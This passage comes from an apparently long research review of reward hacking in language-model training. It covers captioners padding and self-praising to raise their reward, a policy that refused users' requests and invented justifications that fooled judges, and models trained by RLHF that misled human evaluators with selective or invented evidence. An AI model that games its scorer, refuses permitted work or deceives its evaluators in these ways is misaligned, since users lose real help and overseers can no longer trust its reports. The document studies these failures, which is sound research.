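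Scores rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on questions about infographics and from 65.6 to 80.5 on questions about charts, but only from 22.6 to 23.4 on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems. Infographics and charts contain many words and numbers that a caption can copy, so it makes sense that a reward for answerable questions would help most there.

The answerer in this evaluation was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that had supplied the reward. If CapRL-3B had learned a style that suited this answerer, that could have raised both the reward and the test score. The Prism results show that the gains carried over to new images and questions, but they are only weak evidence that the gains would carry over to a different answerer.

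Even so, the answerer worked much better as a reward than the judges Xing and colleagues tried on the same starting model. With UnifiedReward, the reward model that favoured brevity, the captions kept shrinking until the policy wrote only ":description", and the Prism average fell to 38.4. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, the average rose to 42.5, but the captions became long and some included repeated claims that they were high quality. Such claims may raise a judge's score without helping an answerer answer a question about a chart.

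The best evidence that the captions really improved comes from using them as training data. Xing and colleagues had CapRL-3B recaption two existing collections of about a million images each, then trained separate vision-language models on the old and new captions. These models were tested on answering questions directly from images, so no answerer read their captions. Replacing the old captions raised the average score across 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. The comparisons kept the images the same but not the amount of text, so longer captions may account for part of the gain.

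The follow-up results on accuracy are more mixed. Yang and colleagues tested the image captioner on a benchmark for invented details. Its coverage of the image's content rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and its factuality score rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5. *CCCaption* reported that the CapRL captioner invented somewhat more than its starting model. Together, these results suggest that training greatly increased the amount of detail but changed the error rate only a little, and that whether the rate rose or fell depends on the test.

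For video, the captions covered more after training, but their accuracy clearly fell. On Dream-1K, a benchmark that compares video captions with reference descriptions, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B captioner covered 45.4% of the reference content, up from 33.4%, but the share of its statements that the references supported fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. On the object portion of a second benchmark, CaReBench, coverage rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, while the share of supported statements fell from 80.3% to 70.6%.

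Yang and colleagues explain that denser captions contain more small errors and occasional inventions, but also more true details that the references omit. Those omissions can't explain much, because they had Gemini 3 Flash write fuller references and had already relaxed the scoring for plausible details missing from the original references. Gemini 3 Flash also helped write the training questions, so its references may favour the kinds of detail the captioner had learned to include.

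The video captions were still useful as training data. Yang and colleagues continued training a 4-billion-parameter video model on them, and it averaged 45.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6 when it was trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. Most of the difference came from tests of identifying when something happens in a video. On one of these, Charades-STA, the score rose from 14.8 to 31.4, while on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, it rose only from 68.7 to 70.2. The captions contained explicit timestamps, so this pattern would be expected if the new model learned from them.

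The reversed version of the reward, which trains image generators, also raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 59.9 to 71.8 on UniGenBench, a test of how well images match their prompts. However, Yang and colleagues built the training prompts from UniGenBench's own prompts, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar ones.

### Apple's test of the released captioner

Most of these caption benchmarks reward the amount of correct detail. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compared the released CapRL-3B with its starting model on three benchmarks that reflect different ideas of a good caption.

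CaptionQA measures usefulness by checking how well a text-only model can answer questions from the caption. DCScore measures how correct and complete the caption is. CapArena measures preference by comparing captions in pairs, and preferred captions score higher. A model judges the pairs, so the scores estimate what readers would prefer.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (starting model) | CapRL-3B | Ye and colleagues' 3B model | GPT-4o |
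|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 | −3.8 | 10.3 |
| Average caption length | 131 | 403 | 175 | 83 |

CapRL-3B's captions were about three times as long as the starting model's. They were better for answering questions, and beat GPT-4o's captions on CaptionQA, but did worse than the starting model's in the preference contests. Ye and colleagues attribute the worse preference results to CapRL's focus on multiple-choice questions, which they think made the captions too long and less fluent.

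Ye and colleagues propose a rival training method designed to do well on all three kinds of measure, so their choice of benchmarks suits it. Still, their results confirm the main strength of CapRL-3B, whose official release scored 7.6 points higher than their own model on CaptionQA.

The usual faults of model judges also can't easily explain the fall in preference. Such judges often favour longer answers, but here the longer captions lost. Even so, the result would be more convincing if people had compared the captions.

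### Is the signal "hard to hack"?

The results support Yang and colleagues' description of the answerer's signal as "hard-to-hack", but only in a limited sense. The policy could raise its score with self-praise when a judge scored it, but not much when an answerer did. Its gains also carried over to CaptionQA, whose questions came from other researchers. CapRL-3B gained 12.6 points there, which would be surprising if it had mainly learned tricks that worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

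But the same paper describes reward hacking in the broader sense, where the policy raised its reward without writing better. When Yang and colleagues trained the video captioner without a length penalty, its captions kept growing, and eventually more than 30% exceeded the length limit and were cut off. A captioner trained with the penalty did about as well on several video benchmarks with shorter captions, so much of the extra text had added nothing useful.

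The length penalty would not have prevented the problem that Ye and colleagues found, because it begins at 2,048 tokens and CapRL-3B's captions averaged only 403 on their test. A caption can be much too long for a reader well before it reaches the penalty. "Hard to hack" is therefore a fair description if the aim is to convey as many facts as possible to a language model, but it is less accurate if the aim is a caption that people would choose to read.

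### Was the answerer fooled, or did the captions suit it too well?

When the reward rises but readers like the captions less, there are two possible explanations. The captions may have led the answerer to correct answers that they did not support, or they may have contained the information it needed in a form that suited an answerer but not a reader.

CapRL-3B's scores rose on CaptionQA, which uses different questions, and on DCScore, which uses no answerer. Its captions also improved other models when used as training data. These gains would probably have been smaller if CapRL-3B had mostly fooled its answerer. DCScore combines correctness with completeness, so the higher score doesn't show that the captions became more accurate, but it suggests that they described more of the image. The second explanation fits CapRL-3B better. A text-only model can search a 403-word list of details for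 the colour of a frisbee as easily as it can read a short paragraph, while a person would find the list tiresome.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. Their training method uses no answerer and rewards captions separately for correct statements, coverage and good language. When they removed the language reward, the CaptionQA score rose from 75.0 to 76.3 and DCScore from 52.0 to 53.4, but the CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0 and average length rose from 203 to 375. CapRL-3B showed much the same pattern, but here there was no answerer to exploit. Removing the language reward also removed the method's limit on length, so the experiment doesn't show whether poor phrasing or length did more harm. Either way, rewarding correctness and coverage but not readability seems to be enough to produce the problem.

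The falling precision of the video captions fits the same explanation. True details helped the answerer and false ones rarely lowered the reward, but readers had to read both.

"Who in anglicans ?" is harder to classify. The policy earned its reward only when QANet found the right phrase, so QANet's answer was correct, but the string of words it answered barely counts as a question. A more capable answerer might have returned no answer, or it might have guessed what the words meant and given the same answer. Hosking and Riedel did not try a second answerer, so their experiment can't show which would have happened.

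Replacing the answerer with a more capable one should help if the policy is exploiting the answerer's mistakes, but it may not help if the policy is writing captions that contain what the answerer needs and are hard for people to read. It could even make the captions worse, because a more capable answerer could extract the right answers from text that people find still harder to read.

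## Why does a score that tracks quality stop tracking it during training?

An answerer's score can track quality fairly well before a policy trains on it and poorly afterward. In Hosking and Riedel's ratings, the score had a correlation of 0.439 with relevance, yet training on it produced the question "who in anglicans ?". The answerer scores some texts higher than their quality warrants, and training makes the policy produce those texts more often.

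### Mistakes an answerer makes before any training

An answerer may credit a poor text for an answer that it guessed or had already learned in training. It may fail a good text that is too difficult for it. It also ignores anything the questions don't cover. Most measurements of these mistakes come from evaluation research, in which an answerer scores finished summaries and no policy trains on the scores.

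Designers know about the guessing problem. *QuestEval* (2021), which describes a metric for summaries, lets the answerer reply "unanswerable" because a summary may not contain the answer. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on image captioning, tells the answerer not to use its own knowledge or anything it can infer from the question, and to reply "I don't know" if the caption doesn't answer the question. CapRL's answerer has similar instructions. It is harder to find out how well answerers follow these instructions.

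Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, tested whether a question-answering model can tell when a text contains no answer. Their metric, QAEval, generates questions from a human summary and counts how many the model can answer from a machine's summary of the same news. One of them checked 2,900 questions by hand on the TAC'08 benchmark and found that the machine summaries contained the answer to only 14.2% of them. The model's F1 for recognising answerable questions was only 52.4, compared with 92.0 on Wikipedia questions like those it had trained on.

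Some of this drop comes from the mix of questions rather than worse reading. Half of the Wikipedia questions were answerable. An answerer that judged 92% of both answerable and unanswerable questions correctly would get an F1 of 92 there, but only about 77 on a set where 14.2% are answerable. The rest of the drop is still large. But F1 counts both replies to unanswerable questions and failures to reply to answerable ones, so it doesn't measure the rate of false credit. An unsupported reply also earns credit only if it matches the answer key, and a lucky match is much more likely with four options than with free text.

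There is clearer evidence that good texts can score too low. When the answerer and the human annotator agreed that a summary contained an answer, the annotator accepted 84.3% of the answerer's replies, while a program that required an exact match with the known answer accepted only 30.5%. For one question, about what had put Syria under renewed pressure, the known answer was "The February assassination" and the answerer replied "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both phrases describe the same event, but faulty marking would give the reply a score of zero or close to it. Multiple-choice questions like CapRL's avoid this problem. For free-text answers, *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that better marking did not always produce a better metric.

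The questions can cause failures too. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, studied metrics that generate questions from the summary under test and answer them from the original article. Half of Gunasekara and colleagues' reward works in much the same way, but uses a human summary instead of the article. If the summary under test contains a false detail, that detail can end up in a question about a true one. One summary correctly mentioned a collection of matchbox labels but included a made-up period of 15 years. The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" had no answer in the article, so the metric would mark the matchbox labels as false.

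On one set of summaries, the QuestEval metric recognised 56.0% of correct phrases when the question contained no error from the summary, and 30.5% when it contained an invented detail. Kamoi and colleagues also had people write 2,186 questions, but these located errors no better than the automatic ones. Short questions were often ambiguous, and long ones contained more false details. Errors in the questions matter less for a reward that gives the whole summary one score, because they only affect summaries that are already partly false. They would matter more if a developer rewarded or penalised individual phrases.

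Question-answering metrics also leave some of the text unchecked. The metrics in Kamoi and colleagues' study asked only about names and noun phrases, and between 24.5% and 28.9% of the false words lay outside these. Deutsch and colleagues compared their questions with the facts that human annotators had marked in reference summaries. Questions about names covered 57% of these facts, and questions about all short noun phrases covered 91%. For "A Turkish novelist was arrested", even the larger set included a question about who was arrested but none about the novelist's nationality. Arumae and Liu recommended asking about names because they are hard to guess. Following this advice probably reduces false credit from guessing but leaves more of the text unchecked.

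A score with all these faults can still be useful. Deutsch and colleagues compared QAEval's exact-match score with expert ratings on TAC'08. The correlation was 0.93 when they averaged the score over everything a summariser had written, using more than 5,000 questions, but only 0.33 for single summaries, with about 110 questions each. They think the mistakes average out over many questions. Averaging removes random mistakes, as it does the effect of lucky draws of questions in training, but it doesn't remove mistakes that consistently favour one kind of text.

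### How training selects for false credit

Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so it can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Training then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's own training data, where its scores are least reliable.

Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength b. If r(y) is the score of an output y and p₀(y) is its starting probability, the policy that does best on this objective is

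p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because, for any policy q, the objective equals

b × log Z − b × KL(q‖p).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is best when q equals p. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting.

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes good outputs, ordinary bad ones, and a rare kind that is equally bad but that the scorer wrongly gives full marks. The "deserved" score counts both kinds of bad output at 0.3.

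| Kind of output | Score | Starting share | Share at b = 0.1 | Share at b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 30.0% | 96.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary bad | 0.3 | 69.9% | 1.5% | Almost 0 |
| Wrongly credited | 1.0 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 98.7% |
| *Average score* | | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| *Average deserved score* | | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

At b = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a good output by about 2,981 before rescaling, and that of a wrongly credited one by about 22,026. The second factor is only 7.4 times the first, and wrongly credited outputs start out 300 times rarer, so good outputs remain more common. At b = 0.02, the same difference of 0.2 in score makes the second factor 22,026 times the first, and wrongly credited outputs become more common than good ones. The average score rises at each step, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement, even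 though the policy ends up worse than it started.

Being rare does little to stop wrongly credited outputs from overtaking good ones. In this example, this happens once b falls below 0.2/ln(300), or about 0.035. If the wrongly credited outputs were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, they would still overtake the good ones once b fell below about 0.016.

The scorer's treatment of good outputs matters more. If it gave them 1.0 as well, wrongly credited outputs would have no advantage and would stay 300 times rarer than good ones, however weak the penalty was. An answerer's false credit is therefore more dangerous when it also fails good texts. For mistakes that no question covers, training does nothing to remove them. Two captions that differ only in an invented dog get the same score, so the ideal policy keeps them in their original proportions.

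Real training approaches this ideal in small steps and can reinforce a wrongly credited output only after sampling it. Suppose a GRPO group of 16 contains one such output, five good ones and ten ordinary bad ones, with advantages of 1.91, 1.14 and −0.76 respectively. The update still encourages good outputs. Later, when almost all the policy's outputs are good, a group might contain 15 good ones and one that is wrongly credited. Each good output now has an advantage of −0.26, and the wrongly credited one has 3.87. The update now discourages good outputs, although the scorer hasn't changed. Most of the differences in score came from quality at first, but once the ordinary bad outputs are gone, the only remaining difference comes from the scorer's mistake.

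### The founding measurement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to carefully measure how a score stops tracking quality during training. It studied reward models rather than question-answering models, so its evidence about question-answering rewards is indirect.

Collecting enough human ratings to follow quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Because the gold model never changed and was cheap to run, they could follow the whole rise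 and fall of quality.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, mostly with no KL penalty. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gold score:

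- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero by definition. α controls the early improvement and β the later decline, though their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile, the proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

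Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula close to the starting policy, because it makes the initial improvement infinitely steep.

Larger reward models let the policy improve more before it declined. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. This suggests that small reward models guided the policy almost as well as large ones early in training, and differed mainly in how soon they stopped being useful.

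Random noise does not easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

extra points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, the policy gets half a point of real improvement for every point of reward. That is a disappointing return, but it never becomes negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length long after extra length had stopped helping. The wrongly credited outputs in the invented example are an extreme case of this, since the scorer is wrong about all of them, by a wide margin and in the same direction.

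### Does a larger policy exploit its scorer more?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize its proxy more than a smaller one, though they had expected it to. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a proxy of 12 million, and repeated the comparison with a proxy of 3 billion. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It also moved away from its starting point more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps.

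One policy was smaller than the 3-billion-parameter proxy and the other was larger. If a policy became much better at exploiting its scorer once it was larger than the scorer, this comparison should have shown some sign of it. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and describe this part of their work as brief.

The reweighting formula helps explain the result. The multiplier exp(r(y)/b) depends on the score and the penalty, not on which policy wrote the output, so a policy's ability matters only through the share of each kind of output it starts with. Suppose a better policy starts with 60% good outputs instead of 30%, and still writes wrongly credited ones 0.1% of the time. The wrongly credited outputs then overtake the good ones at b = 0.031 instead of 0.035, a small difference. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger policy may just be a more accurate model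 of the human-written examples it first learned from.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested more policy sizes and got a mixed result. Policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better of two stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about 460 steps. When the judge gave only its choice, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450.

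Larger policies may find a scorer's weaknesses sooner, which would explain the first pattern. Raychev and colleagues mention this possibility but say their results don't identify a mechanism. The pattern doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, since Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from their starting points and Raychev and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of steps. Because of this pattern, a developer who stops training at a fixed step could go well past the peak with a large policy but not with a small one. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter policy's early peak was higher than any peak the smaller policies reached with the reasoning judge.

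Both studies use a learned model as the standard of quality, and such models have their own weaknesses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' successful runs, 94% of the stories had the same opening line at the point where the gold judge rated the policy highest.

### How much optimisation can a scorer support?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models with more training data gave better results, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. It concerns two quantities, the number M of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and K, the KL divergence that the developer allows. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

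σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that suit a given prompt. They also prove that, when K and the amount of relevant data are large, a well-chosen set of comparisons allows a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit.

The formula treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. For large n, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ × √(2 log n) above the average. A policy with a divergence of K can be about as selective as someone choosing from e^K responses, which gives the limit σ × √(2K). The M comparisons set a second limit, because they involve at most 2M different responses and give no reason to prefer any response outside that set. The lower of the two limits applies.

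K should therefore grow roughly in line with log(pM). A smaller K underuses the data, while a larger one moves the policy further than the data can justify and risks overoptimisation. Extra data also raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Their experiment followed the 2022 design with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A single fixed model with 4 billion parameters generated all the responses. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of optimisation. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

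A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The square-root version led more clearly with the two larger proxies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The new work changes how to read the 2022 curves, because a better-informed reward model moves the peak just as a larger one does. A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore optimise a little further. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, not how far quality falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and trained no policies, so their results don't show how policy size matters. A developer also can't simply apply the formula to a ready-made answerer like CapRL's, because it did not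 learn its task from a countable set of preference comparisons.

### When the policy is stronger than its scorer

A stronger policy might find wrongly credited outputs sooner if it produces them more often at the start. For example, it may be able to write wrong answers detailed and fluent enough to get credit from a scorer that can't check them. If 0.1% of a policy's outputs are wrongly credited, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain at least one. If 1% are, about 15% of groups do, and training can start reinforcing them much earlier. But a stronger policy also makes fewer ordinary mistakes, some of which a scorer would have credited by accident, so its initial share of wrongly credited outputs could just as well be lower.

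A score can stop tracking quality even when the policy is weaker than the scorer, as long as the policy sometimes writes something the scorer overrates. Hosking and Riedel's small network learned by trial and error what QANet would reward, and a weak policy could do the same with a far more capable scorer.

A sufficiently capable policy could also work out what its scorer gets wrong without trial and error, and deliberately write answers that exploit those mistakes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

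## Is a weaker scorer gamed more, and does its accuracy predict this?

Policies usually game an inaccurate scorer sooner and more heavily than an accurate one. But developers normally measure a scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs before any policy trains against it, and several scorers that did well on such tests failed once training began. The experiments that show this used judges and verifiers rather than question-answering models, so they are indirect evidence about question-answering rewards.

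### Two verifiers for the same policy

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B to grade its responses against a rubric. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the grader. A panel of three frontier models provided the reference score.

The simplest way to look for gaming would be to subtract the panel's reward from the verifier's. However, part of that difference exists before training, because the verifier already makes mistakes about the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the verifier marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met at the checkpoint before, 25 steps earlier. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that every member of the panel rejects:

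exploitation rate = points for newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / points for all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the 3-point criterion is the only one that every panel member rejects. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one member had accepted it, the rate would have been zero, so the measure probably underestimates false credit.

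| Subject and verifier | Agreement with the panel on the starting model | Criteria wrongly credited to the starting model | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed at 19–28% |

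The verifier's agreement with the panel was 83%, but by the end of training about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was undeserved. The figures differ partly in which criteria they include. Agreement covers every criterion, including the many that the starting model's responses plainly fail. In medicine, the panel gave those responses only about a quarter of the available points. The exploitation rate covers only the criteria where the verifier's verdict has just changed, and many of those are probably borderline.

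The weak verifier helped at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a separate test of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this policy lost a quarter of its gain, although the scores they list give about a fifth. With GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

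This is good evidence that the choice of verifier matters, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so they can't estimate how much the results vary between runs. The two verifiers also differ in more than accuracy, since GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not.

### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave credit but no panel member did. They had GPT-5.4, one of the panel's members, describe what went wrong in each case, then grouped the descriptions into three types.

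To see how the types differ, suppose a criterion requires a response to state that a drug can damage the liver and to recommend regular blood tests.

- The verifier accepts part of the requirement. It gives credit to a response that mentions liver damage but not the tests. This type made up 36.0% of cases.
- The verifier treats something unstated as stated. The response recommends blood tests, and the verifier assumes that it has also explained the risk to the liver. This type made up 34.6%.
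- The verifier matches the topic but not the claim. The response discusses the drug's side effects in general, and the verifier accepts that as close enough. This type made up 29.4%.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B. The policy wrote more text that came close to meeting the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, accepted more of it. The mix of types of false credit was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training, so the policy apparently didn't find a trick that worked on only one of them.

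Answerers can make the second mistake too, for example by inferring sunny weather from a caption that mentions only a beach.

### The same verifier with larger policies

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as verifier and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but the exploitation rate still began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

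The largest policy did not show the steepest rise in gaming. It should have if gaming got much worse as the policy became more capable relative to its verifier. This result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimise its reward model more. But with one run per size, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The result also can't show what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its scorer. GPT-4o-mini was weaker than the panel and other verifiers, but Mahmoud and colleagues never compared it with the policies, so even the 32-billion-parameter policy may not have been more capable than GPT-4o-mini.

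### A better verifier can't repair the rubric

Even training with the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, did not guarantee better responses. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the final medical policy trained with this verifier against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

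The panel also rated the responses on scales of 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Similarly, CapRL-3B's captions became longer and more detailed but did worse in preference contests.

The rubrics help explain the result. About 90% of their points rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A verifier can apply such a rubric perfectly and still encourage long responses that contain more false statements. With the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, overall quality in medicine still fell by about 1 point, compared with about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

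HealthBench did not reveal this decline, probably because it also scores responses with rubrics, and about three-quarters of the rubrics' weight is for including something. The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because its instructions told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. This may have favoured the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people make the comparison.

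### Judges that reason before they score

GPT-OSS-120B, the verifier in that experiment, supplied the reference score in another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a set of smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9, trained policies against those judges, and then used GPT-OSS-120B to score the resulting policies.

The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of those that reasoned first had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

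All the policies eventually gamed the judges that scored immediately. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and let the GPT-OSS-120B scores peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of the policies, did not prevent the fall.

The policies trained against reasoning judges seemed to do much better, as their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising. But a judge's accuracy on fixed data did not predict which outcome would follow. The agreement figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement.

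| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed data | Policies' later scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, but did not learn from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasons, and learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasons, and learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

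A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement on fixed data would have picked one that the policies gamed. The judge with the lowest agreement produced policies that scored well. Two of the reasoning judges differed in agreement by only 0.1 points but led to opposite results.

The policies made slow progress for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores rose quickly. In more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, the Llama policy did not do what the user had asked. It refused, invented a justification, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores, and rewriting its instructions several times did not solve the problem.

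The same policy also got an undeservedly high score from a judge outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below o3 (92.4%). The two Qwen policies did not do as well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

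Training against a small judge therefore led an 8-billion-parameter policy to outputs that also fooled two larger judges, both almost certainly more capable than the policy.

One likely reason is that the small judge had learned GPT-OSS-120B's way of reasoning, including some of its mistakes. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned it gamed their own judge but did not score well with GPT-OSS-120B. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

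The experiment also shows that a reference score can fail. If Liu and colleagues had relied on GPT-OSS-120B's scores without reading the outputs, they would have concluded that reasoning judges had largely solved the problem.

### When people were the evaluators

People can also become worse at judging a policy after the policy trains against a model that imitates their judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using Llama-2-7B on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

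The researchers trained the policy in separate runs with two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. The researchers then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, using the passage and the policy's argument.

Training hardly improved the policy's accuracy, but human evaluators accepted its answers more often. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators' comments suggest that the trained policy defended its wrong answers with selective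 or invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors.

A second experiment, on programming, gave a similar result. The reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. Evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points, even though they had ten minutes and could run the programs.

These evaluators were weaker than the policy only in a limited sense. An experienced reader understands a story better than Llama-2-7B, but three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would persist with more time. The evaluators also never scored the policy during training, so what it had learned from one scorer worked on another, as with Liu and colleagues' policy and GPT-4.1.

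### A more accurate verifier that was easier to game

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because each problem has a known answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve math problems and compared several ways of checking its answers against the known ones.

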